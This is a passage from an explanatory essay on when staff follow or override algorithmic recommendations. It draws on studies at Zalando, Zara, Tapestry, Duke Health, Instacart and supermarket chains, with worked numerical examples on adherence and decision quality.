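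So a ban on overrides would have prevented some good decisions, although complete freedom also allowed some bad ones. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good overrides worked because managers could go beyond the algorithm's safety limits, which restrict how far a price can move from one week to the next. These limits protect Zalando from acting on a bad forecast, but they also block the algorithm from making a deep discount when one is right. A manager who knows the category can still make it. If this explanation is correct, some of the managers' value came from the freedom to act on a forecast that already supported their decision, and not only from private information.

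The experiments may make the managers' discounts look worse than they were, because the results cover only two weeks of profit. Blocking a discount leaves more clothes in the warehouse, and the company may have to sell them for even less at the end of the season. Still, the first experiment's result is consistent with evidence from Zara, where Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers reduced revenue when they departed from a markdown tool's advice.

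### Why staff order less after running out

Bengü Özdemir and Antti Tenhiälä wrote *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, the study of the European chain where staff left most proposed orders unchanged. They found that staff cut the proposed order 20.7% of the time if the item had run out in the past week, compared with 14.6% for other items. This is odd, because one would expect people to order more of something that had just run out.

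The proposed explanation is censorship bias, the habit of treating recorded sales as demand. Suppose a store stocks 20 packs of ham and sells the last one at three in the afternoon. It records 20 sales, but customers might have bought 30 if the shelf had stayed full. Ordering software can estimate the ten missed sales from how fast the ham sold before it ran out, and propose ordering 30. The person checking the order remembers selling 20 and cuts it to 22. The ham sells out again the next afternoon, and the store records 22 sales, so 22 looks like the right order.

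Özdemir and Tenhiälä call the result a self-inflicted stockout. They estimate that when staff cut an order for an item that had recently run out, it ran out again with a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for cuts to other items. Only part of this gap comes from the bias, because some items are prone to running out. They calculate in *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* that a recent stockout raises the risk of another by 6.5 percentage points even when staff don't change the order.

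Staff also tended to cut proposals that were large compared with their recent orders. This habit was a stronger predictor of cuts than censorship bias, but it did less damage. In data from two other stores of the chain, most cuts (688 of 842) did not lead to a stockout, and these cuts reduced stock that might have spoiled.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* describes a field experiment in which store managers made the opposite mistake, tending to increase the recommended quantity when they followed the advice to order. They also got the timing wrong, as they kept postponing orders when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not.

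The same experiment found a "compliance trap", in which managers followed the system least when it was most accurate. The likely reason is that steady demand is easy for both the algorithm and managers to predict, so the algorithm does well but managers feel they don't need it. When demand is erratic, the algorithm does badly and managers find the task hard, so they rely on the system just when their own judgement would be most useful. The car-parts managers did change their behaviour in the right direction, overriding slightly more often when the model had less information.

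Advice can help even when managers use it imperfectly. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced ordering recommendations in some stores but not others. Service levels, which measure how reliably a store has what customers want, improved by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent less time on orders each day. Because the experiment compared managers who had advice with managers who had none, it shows that the advice was useful, but not whether the stores would have done even better without overrides.

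### When staff know something the system does not

Supermarket managers seem to have sometimes improved on their ordering system's recommendations. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined orders for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The system did not factor in the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales a store could make by keeping its shelves better stocked. The results suggest that managers took account of both.

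These managers had a more complete idea than the system of what a good order was, so they did not need to forecast demand better than it did. The car-parts merchants' advantage was in forecasting demand for new products. Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a rule that learned from the managers' changes and did better than the managers, spreading the work of handling deliveries more evenly while keeping about the same amount of stock. Meehl's followers would have expected this. The nurses' union could answer that if the chain had banned overrides from the start, nobody would have discovered what the system was missing.

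Staff can also notice when a system breaks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, one of Green's examples. Call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Software gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as past contact with child welfare services. If the score for the risk of removal from home is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

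Some time after launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the real figures, so the software had shown workers some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the scores they were shown.

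The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. A worker who found several earlier investigations on file had good reason to doubt a low score. This is good evidence for keeping people in the decision, although most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones. The researchers also used the software's own corrected score as the standard, so the comparison shows that workers noticed a malfunction, but not that they would have outperformed the software when it was working.

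*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a pilot in a city inspections department. Inspectors received lists of restaurants to visit. Some restaurants came from the inspectors' own rankings, some from a simple average of each restaurant's past violations, and some from a more complex model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The restaurants chosen by the algorithms had over 50% more violations than those chosen by the inspectors, and the simple average did nearly as well as the complex model. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the restaurants the algorithms had chosen.

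Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that the inspectors were overriding recommendations to save travel time, catch up on overdue inspections, or concentrate on serious violations or popular restaurants. Algorithm aversion is also an unlikely explanation, since the department had not told inspectors that the recommendations came from algorithms. The inspectors seem to have rejected restaurants that didn't match their own ideas about which ones were likely to break the rules. They were relying on a rule of thumb that predicted violations less well than the algorithm did, whereas the call workers could compare a score with the family's file.

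### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

If merchants know more about demand for new parts, a retailer can use that knowledge without letting them make the stocking decision. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested this at a spare-parts chain by letting merchants change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm used its own forecast.

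This result is the best recent evidence for keeping staff involved. Merchants corrected one input to the decision and left the rest of the calculation alone, whereas in the 2020 experiment, which found a 5.77% loss, they overrode the final decision. That difference may well explain why one experiment found a gain and the other a loss, but the two ran separately, so other differences could also have contributed.

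The newer study supports the earlier finding on new products. In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues report that merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error by more than half for growth products but made almost no difference to accuracy for established ones.

In the appendix, which covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products, nearly all of the extra profit from the merchants' changes came from the top-earning fifth of products. Changes to some low earners slightly reduced profit. Merchants nevertheless adjusted about four in five established products, regardless of how much the products earned. The chain could have kept most of the gain and saved a good deal of work by asking merchants to review only the top earners.

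Kesavan and colleagues also work out when an adjustment improves a forecast. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 50 and the store will sell 40. A merchant who cuts the forecast to 35 improves it, because the error falls from 10 to 5. Cutting it to 20 makes it worse, because the error rises to 20, even though the merchant was right that the forecast was too high.

The general condition compares two quantities. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it. The variance of the error after the change is

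var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds variance of its own, var(η). Adjustments reduce the total variance only if they tend to offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough, that is, if cov(ε, η) is less than −½var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,768. Merchants whose private information is real but too weak to meet this condition could make the forecasts worse.

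Asking staff for their forecasts may also make them more willing to accept the advice. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* found this effect among vending-machine workers.

### Predicting overrides

Where staff can change the final decision, an employer can try to sort good overrides from bad ones before they take effect. Zalando could do this with its ranking, because it can calculate the predicted margin before it knows how a price will perform. It could block the lowest-ranked overrides and allow the rest. But the ranking depends on Zalando's predictions, so the company could also block a manager who is right about something those predictions leave out.

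The supermarket chain could use a simpler rule and block any cut to an order if the item ran out in the past week. Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated several such rules on the 842 cuts from the two additional stores, 154 of which led to stockouts:

| Rule | Cuts blocked | Stockouts avoided | Profit from avoided lost sales | Cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block cuts of below-average size | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
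| Block cuts of above-average size | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Block cuts after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The percentages in the last two columns have different bases, and the profit on an average item was about four times its holding cost. Allowing for this difference, the third rule earned about four times what it cost. Blocking small cuts avoided the most stockouts but lost money, because it also prevented hundreds of sensible reductions. A live trial might produce smaller gains, because the simulation ignores customers who buy something similar when a shelf is empty, and staff who know about the rule might find ways around it.

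Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, tried changing the advice itself. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers who are told which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some found that a smaller box would do because they could fold or squeeze items, which the software did not account for. The researchers call these information deviations. In what they call complexity deviations, workers disliked the instructions or could not follow them exactly, and typically switched to a larger box.

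The researchers' new algorithm predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, it reduced switches to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The original instructions used box space more efficiently, but only if workers could carry them out. The algorithm does not target switches to smaller boxes, where workers often improved on the instructions.

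### Advice for people who will not always follow it

Each package involves a single decision, but when one decision leads to another, following only some of the advice can be worse than following none of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a two-step example, which they compare to a doctor using an unfamiliar treatment.

On their numbers, the doctor's usual practice is worth 0.50. The software recommends a new treatment and then a particular follow-up, which together are worth 0.55. But a doctor who starts the new treatment and then falls back on an old habit at the second step ends up with −0.45. Suppose doctors follow each piece of advice 80% of the time:

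| What the doctor does | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to usual practice from the start | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Follows both recommendations | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Follows the first but not the second | 0.16 | −0.45 |
| Average | | 0.38 |

The average of 0.38 is well below the 0.50 that doctors achieved without advice, even though the recommended plan is better than their usual practice. In this example, the advice helps only if doctors follow it more than 95% of the time.

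Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore propose adherence-aware recommendations. The designer estimates how often people will follow the advice, then chooses the advice that gives the best result at that rate. Here the software should recommend the new treatment only if adherence exceeds 95%, and the usual practice otherwise.

Partial adherence can also do better than both usual practice and the software's plan if the doctor's old habit at the second step is better than what the software recommends there. In the paper's example, doctors who follow half of the advice average 0.775, compared with 0.50 for usual practice and 0.55 for the software's plan.

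The basic method treats departures from the advice as random or assumes they do the most harm possible. The merchants with new parts and the call workers with faulty scores had reasons for departing from the advice, so a system designed this way could lose the benefit of what they knew. The method suits tasks where an employer has already checked that overrides add little. The employer also needs to know what staff do when they ignore the advice, and one way to find out is to run the software in shadow mode before launch.

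## What leads staff to follow or ignore a recommendation

People don't seem to start out disliking algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People often become reluctant to follow an algorithm after they see it make mistakes.

### After the first mistake

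*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this reaction. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done, using application details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

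People made 15–29% more error than the model on this task, yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who hadn't. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human, and even they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly put people off choosing the human. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who shrugs off picking a slow route but loses confidence in a GPS that makes the same mistake.

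When the researchers made the bonus easier to earn, participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less. The store managers who followed their ordering system least when demand was steady may also have been confident in their own judgement. Participants also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, which suggests that aversion is strongest among people whose judgement the tool would replace. This comparison is between two separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence.

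No system predicts demand or illness perfectly, so staff will see any tool make mistakes. But the participants were mostly students and online workers with no private information about the people they were judging. A buyer with ten years in the job has better reasons than they did to trust her own judgement, though those reasons may still not be good enough. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with expertise relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

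### The right to make small changes

The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' maths scores and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

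A second experiment, with 816 online workers, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. When they could not change them, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could adjust forecasts by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. A change of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people apparently wanted some say in the result but did not need much.

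In both experiments, participants who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had been free to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose the algorithm again, even after learning how far off the forecasts had been.

These results favour tight limits on overrides, like the Chinese vending-machine retailer's cap of two changes per machine. A tight limit makes the tool acceptable and restricts the harm a bad change can do, but it also constrains staff who know that a recommendation is badly wrong. The observer in Meehl's example, who knows that the man has broken his leg, needs to reject the forecast completely, and being allowed to lower it by two points would not help.

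Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found a similar preference for control in a laboratory market. Their 300 participants ran firms that competed in pairs, and the firm with the lower price won all the customers. Some participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, others could receive its recommendations and override them, and the rest had no algorithm. Between 45% and 86% of those with a choice adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. Adoption was 29 percentage points higher among participants who could override the algorithm than among those who could only delegate fully, and it fell over the five games in both groups.

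Players who adopted the algorithm did not always follow it. The algorithm was designed to maximise profit, and it had learned to keep both firms at a price of 4, the most that customers would pay, and to punish undercutting with a low price. When both firms let it set their prices, the price stayed at 4. When it only made recommendations, both firms adopted it in 62% to 72% of markets, but players often overrode it and undercut each other. By the last game the average price was about 2.2, compared with 3.1 among players who had no algorithm. The overrides benefited customers by lowering prices, but a firm that measured only adoption would have wrongly judged the tool a success.

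### Using workers' own forecasts

Staff can also influence a recommendation by giving the system information beforehand. Kawaguchi tested this with a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then used that week's sales to improve its next choice. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers did not follow it. Workers were slightly more willing to follow the algorithm when it used their own forecasts, according to a summary by HKUST (2023), Kawaguchi's university in Hong Kong.

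Workers may have accepted the advice more readily because they had contributed to it. The advice may also have moved closer to what they would have done anyway, in which case adherence could rise without much change in what the machines sold. The method worked better for workers with more experience and more delegated authority, though the experiment did not assign these characteristics at random.

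The workers already had a financial incentive to increase sales. HKUST (2022) reports that when asked why they ignored the advice, they mainly blamed the extra work. Restocking a machine with different drinks takes more effort than clicking to accept an order.

### Who benefits and who does the work

Kellogg, Sendak and Balu (2022), in *AI on the Front Lines*, heard similar complaints when they followed 15 decision support tools at Duke Health, an American hospital group, over five years. One tool identified heart attack patients who did not need intensive care. Intensive care leaders had asked for it to prevent overcrowding in their unit, but emergency doctors had to enter the data in a system outside their normal routine. The emergency doctors gained little from the tool, and managers could now see when a doctor went against its recommendation. One emergency doctor objected, "We don't need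 a tool to tell us how to do our job." The launch failed within three weeks.

Predictions tend to create this imbalance because they let someone act earlier. The extra work falls on people near the start of a process, while the savings appear further along. An emergency doctor could therefore believe the tool was accurate and still have no reason to use it.

Duke handled a later tool differently. Cardiologists there wanted to identify patients with low-risk blood clots in the lungs who could go home. The developers asked emergency doctors what made these patients difficult, and learned that it was hard to prepare them for discharge quickly and make sure they got follow-up care. The team then worked to make follow-up appointments easier to arrange. Hospital leaders also began to assess emergency doctors on how well they identified these patients.

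For a tool that detected kidney disease, Duke moved some of the work to other people. Kidney specialists, who stood to benefit most, helped clean the data. Family doctors were already receiving too many alerts, so Duke created a clinical post to monitor more than 50,000 adults. When the tool flagged a patient, the person in this post checked the medical record and contacted the family doctor only if the risk looked real. This spared the doctors false alarms, but Duke had to pay for the post, and a mistake by the reviewer could keep a correct alert from reaching the doctor.

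Some staff objected to losing the parts of the job they valued most. Emergency doctors wanted to keep making the final diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and ordering tests and drugs. The developers left those tasks to the doctors and used the tool to help with work they cared about less. The developers also asked people who had built the existing sepsis tool to help design the test of its replacement. A retailer likewise asked the staff who allocate shoes to stores to help design its test. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who help choose what to test will pick the hardest parts of their work, so an organisation that wants to start with easy tasks will have to negotiate with them.

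At another retailer, fashion buyers rejected a tool that advised them on what to buy, so the developers built one that helped store merchants decide when to mark down unsold clothes. The possible savings were smaller, but the merchants used it.

Kellogg and colleagues focused on successful tools and used no comparison group, so their cases cannot show which remedy caused the success. Their explanation still fits Kawaguchi's results better than a general distrust of algorithms does.

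Even a small amount of effort can keep staff from acting on a recommendation. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*, describes a study of hotel pricing by Garcia and colleagues. The hotel managers had valuable private information, but they changed prices too rarely because leaving them alone was easier. The algorithm gave exaggerated recommendations to get them to act. Letting the algorithm set prices by itself would have produced substantially better results, even without the managers' information.

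Staff can also be more likely to follow a recommendation when changing it takes more effort. In the supermarket chain where staff left 79% of orders unchanged, accepting an order took less work than correcting it, so staff may have accepted some orders only because they were busy.

### What staff gain or lose by overriding

Performance pay can increase the use of advice when following it is easy. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, people estimating the prices of Airbnb rentals relied more on an algorithm when their pay depended on their performance. Accepting a number on a screen took almost no effort, which may be why the incentive worked there and not for the vending-machine workers.

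Staff may also override a recommendation to protect their reputations. Weitzner (2024) presents a theoretical model of this in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. In the model, only highly skilled workers know more than the algorithm and should sometimes override it. Less skilled workers should always follow it, but they make unnecessary overrides because an override looks like a sign of skill. If this holds in practice, a manager who praises staff for correctly overriding the software could encourage more bad overrides.

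Fear of blame leads staff to follow recommendations, as with American doctors who risk prosecution if they prescribe opioids against a risk score. Recording every override could encourage staff either to follow recommendations or to ignore them, depending on what they expect managers to do with the record.

### What experience changes

Staff can compare a recommendation with their own experience. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Asian platform that advised drivers where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their own experience of a place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something different.

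The platform designed its advice to make the whole system more efficient, which does not always suit the individual driver. A driver who waits at a busy station instead of heading for an underserved suburb may be making a sensible choice for herself. Better predictions would not remove that conflict, though paying drivers to go to the suburb might. Drivers also influence one another, which suggests that a tool's first users matter, because if they ignore it, their colleagues may too.

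Experience had a more positive effect at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company whose shoppers collect customers' orders in supermarkets. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, by Knight, who works for Instacart, Mitrofanov and Netessine, tested a tool that shows shoppers where products are and suggests a route around the store. The experiment randomly assigned the tool among nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 stores, according to *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, an operations research association. On average, shoppers with the tool picked items 3.29% faster and had 3.83% fewer refunds.

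The benefit depended heavily on how often the shopper had worked in that store. Among the more experienced half of shoppers, the tool saved about 134 seconds per trip. Among the less experienced half, it added 23 seconds and did not significantly reduce refunds. On average, the tool saved about 105 seconds when workloads were high and 34 seconds when they were low.

One drawback was that shoppers had to calibrate their phones before they could use the route. *The Impact of AI Technology on the Productivity of Gig Economy Workers* (2023), an earlier version of the study, found that consulting the guidance also took time. The least experienced shoppers used the guidance most but, INFORMS reports, did not consistently get better results.

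Skill, which Knight and colleagues measured by past performance, is distinct from experience. The tool reduced picking time by about 3% for lower-skilled shoppers and 2% for higher-skilled ones, narrowing the gap between them. But the lower-skilled shoppers needed experience to get the tool's full benefit.

After calibration failed, shoppers were 1.7 percentage points less likely to switch on the route on their next trip. This looks like a mild version of the reaction in Dietvorst's experiments, although some of these shoppers' phones may still not have been working properly.

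Other kinds of advice can help newcomers more than experienced staff. In a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in the special issue, a meal-delivery company gave customer-service agents suggested replies, and the least experienced agents gained most. This may be because a suggested reply is almost ready to send, whereas a shopper has to match a route to an unfamiliar store. An organisation should report pilot results separately for new and experienced staff, since an average can hide a loss for one group.

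### Why more adherence can mean worse decisions

An employer who has paid for a tool may want staff to follow it as often as possible. If managers set adherence targets and question every override, staff will probably reject fewer correct recommendations, but they may also reject fewer wrong ones.

The table uses hypothetical figures to show how such a campaign could affect the two groups of staff in the earlier example, whose system is right 90% of the time. The campaign raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 95% among the hesitant staff and from 98% to 99% among the careful staff, but it cuts both groups' catch rate from 50% to 20%.

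| Per 1,000 recommendations | Hesitant staff, before | Hesitant staff, after | Careful staff, before | Careful staff, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 720 | 855 | 882 | 891 |
| Right advice rejected | 180 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong advice followed | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong advice caught | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Adherence | 77.0% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Good decisions | 770 | 875 | 932 | 911 |

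Adherence rises in both groups, but the careful staff make 21 fewer good decisions. In general, let p be the system's accuracy, Δa the increase in the share of right advice that staff accept, and d the fall in their catch rate. Then:

change in adherence = p·Δa + (1 − p)·d

change in the share of good decisions = p·Δa − (1 − p)·d

Accepting more wrong advice adds to adherence and subtracts from good decisions, so the adherence figure cannot reveal whether the campaign worked.

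The hesitant staff make more good decisions after the campaign, but even they could do more harm. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the total harm from their mistakes rises from 680 units to 845.

Staff may also follow advice too closely when they know best. In three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, described in the special issue's introduction, people predicted demand by averaging their own estimate with the algorithm's in roughly fixed proportions. They gave the algorithm too much weight when their private information was valuable and too little when it was not. A general campaign to follow the algorithm would correct the second error but worsen the first.

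Too much confidence in a tool can also lead people to put less effort into their own work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed number of hours between projects. If the AI's contribution to a project is equivalent to g hours of human effort, and the worker adds t hours, the project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−g−t). Each project also takes some fixed time, regardless of t.

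Suppose the worker has 100 hours, and each project takes one fixed hour plus any effort the worker adds. Without AI, the best plan is to add about 1.15 hours of effort per project, which yields around 32 successes. If an AI contributes the equivalent of 12 minutes of effort, a worker who judges it correctly adds about 0.85 hours and achieves 35 successes. A worker who overestimates its contribution at 42 minutes adds no effort, and finishes 100 projects but succeeds in only about 18. Mild scepticism can help the employer in this model, because it keeps workers putting effort into each project.

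### What to measure instead

An organisation should measure separately how often staff accept right recommendations and how often they catch wrong ones. It can do this by taking a random sample of cases and establishing which recommendations were right. The sample has to include recommendations that staff followed, because a review of overrides alone would miss all 80 wrong recommendations that staff accept after the campaign in the table.

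When nobody can tell afterwards what the rejected option would have achieved, a company can ignore some staff overrides at random, as the car-parts retailer did. A hospital could not safely do that with treatment decisions, but it could ask independent clinicians to judge a sample without telling them what the software recommended. Either way, the organisation should weight mistakes by how serious they are, count the time staff spend on the tool, and compare the results with what the system and the staff would each achieve alone.

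Adherence is still worth recording because it can warn of problems. A sudden drop may mean that the system has broken, as it did at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Adherence close to 100% may mean that the system is excellent or that staff have stopped reading its recommendations, and only checking the accepted cases can show which.

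## Explaining recommendations that look wrong

Explaining surprising advice can help staff accept it when it is right without helping them reject it when it is wrong. Both matter, because the system is right less often than usual when an experienced worker disagrees with it.

Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no recommendation in 90% of cases, an experienced worker would be right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases. The system would be right in 180 of those and the worker in 80, so the system's accuracy in disputed cases is only 69%. If the worker were as accurate as the system, that figure would be 50%.

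The table compares two explanations of those 260 disputed recommendations. The first is merely persuasive, so the worker accepts an extra 20% of the right recommendations and an extra 20% of the wrong ones. The second helps the worker judge, so the worker accepts an extra 10% of the right ones and catches an extra 10% of the wrong ones.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Good decisions | Recommendations followed |
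|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | +36 | +16 | +20 | +52 |
| Helps the worker judge | +18 | −8 | +26 | +10 |

The persuasive explanation raises adherence more, but the other explanation leads to more good decisions. If following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the persuasive explanation does more harm than good. The best-documented field case, at Zara, measured adherence.

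### Why Zara's managers kept cutting prices

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. Each country has one manager who sets the prices with help from a small committee and usually revises them every week. There can be hundreds of prices to set.

Before Zara had a pricing tool, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. The report estimated when each price category (a set of similar products sold at the same price) would run out, by dividing its remaining stock by its current weekly sales. If that date fell after the end of the sale, managers usually cut the price. They also cut prices to reduce their own workload. Under company rules, two categories that reach the same price have to stay together for the rest of the sale, which leaves one fewer price to set. Managers generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

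Clearing the racks sounds sensible, but it can lose money. Suppose a country has 100 jumpers left with four weeks to go, and sells 20 a week at €25. The stock will last five weeks, so the old rule calls for a markdown. Suppose also that the jumpers would all sell at €18:

| Price | Sold in four weeks | Left over | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | 80 | 20 | €2,000 |
| €18 | 100 | 0 | €1,800 |

Keeping the price at €25 earns €200 more, plus whatever Zara can get for the 20 leftover jumpers. A markdown would earn more only if all the jumpers sold at a price above €20, or somewhat higher if the leftovers are worth something. The right recommendation is therefore to keep the price at €25 even though some jumpers remain unsold, which looks wrong to a manager who has spent years clearing stock.

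Zara's tool forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in Belgium and Ireland, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' pay depended on the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the tool without being forced to. The company introduced the tool gradually in other countries until 2012.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that in the autumn-winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries, where another company ran them. Franchise managers set a lower price than the tool recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Often the tool recommended no change and the manager marked the product down anyway. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20%.

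The pattern of overrides suggests that managers were still following the old rule. In both kinds of country, for each extra week the stock would take to run out, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the tool. When they overrode it, they also tended to end up with fewer price categories than it recommended.

Workload affected the two groups differently. For each additional price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest, without testing it, that the managers of Zara's own stores, who all worked at its headquarters in Spain, may have felt a need to prove themselves in front of colleagues.

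The tool's screen probably didn't help, because its designers had copied the old reports, which kept stock levels and run-out dates prominent. When a manager changed a price, the tool recalculated its revenue forecast, but seeing the forecast evidently didn't change many managers' minds.

### A number managers could compare

In 2011 Zara added a revenue measure to the screen. It showed revenue from the clearance sale so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This was the figure the company most wanted managers to improve, but displaying it had no significant effect on adherence.

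A manager who saw a score of 42, for example, could not tell whether it was good. In 2012 Zara added the manager's own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. If last year's score was 38, the manager could see that this year's sale was going better, even with a lot of stock left. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the 46.4% baseline, relative to countries where Zara owned the stores.

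Both changes showed managers the tool's goal without explaining how it forecast demand, and the second put that goal in terms they already understood. This seems to have answered their objection better than a description of the algorithm would have, because their old rule served a different goal.

The evidence is imperfect because Zara changed the screen in every country at once, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to use the company's own stores as the comparison group. Managers of those stores had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too. If they did, the 9.5 points would understate the effect. The researchers doubt that the second change worked just by reminding franchise managers that the tool existed, since the first change would also have reminded them.

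Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since managers with unusually low or high adherence in one sale would probably have moved closer to the average in the next. But that would not explain why average adherence rose.

Revenue performance also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed in those years, so we can't credit all of it to the new screen. Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes.

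More importantly, the study did not test whether managers got better at rejecting bad recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that managers occasionally know about a trend or a special day that the tool misses, so some of the extra adherence may have replaced good overrides. The pilot's results make a net gain more likely than a loss, but the 9.5 points alone do not establish a gain.

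### Tapestry and the model nobody could question

Managers at Zara could see little of the reasoning behind a price. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment that tested what happens when staff can see more of it. The experiment took place at Tapestry, the New York company that owns the Coach and Kate Spade brands, and studied its allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each store.

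For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information on promotions and holidays. Allocators could understand the average but not how the model worked. Both produced recommendations that conflicted with allocators' first judgements.

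Allocators accepted more of the advice from the model they could not understand, and they performed better with it. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that this was true even where the two systems performed about equally well. In those cases, overruling the simpler system led to more stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call overconfident troubleshooting. Staff reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the system and the process it describes. In interviews, allocators said they made up stories about how the inputs had led to a recommendation, then used those stories to overrule it.

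Suppose a store sold 10 units of a bag in each of two weeks and then 4 in the latest week. A weighted average that counts the latest week at 50% and the earlier two at 30% and 20% comes to 7. An allocator who can see the calculation notices that the latest week pulled the number down, remembers that it rained, and sends 10 bags. If the rain kept customers away, that is a good use of private information, but if customers had lost interest in the bag, the store now has too many. The rain explanation can sound convincing in both cases, and the calculation does not show whether it is correct.

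Allocators could not examine how the machine learning model reached its recommendations, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing, in which people who are unsure what to do follow others with similar knowledge and experience. They conclude that the colleagues' involvement, together with the allocators' inability to question the model, led allocators to accept its advice.

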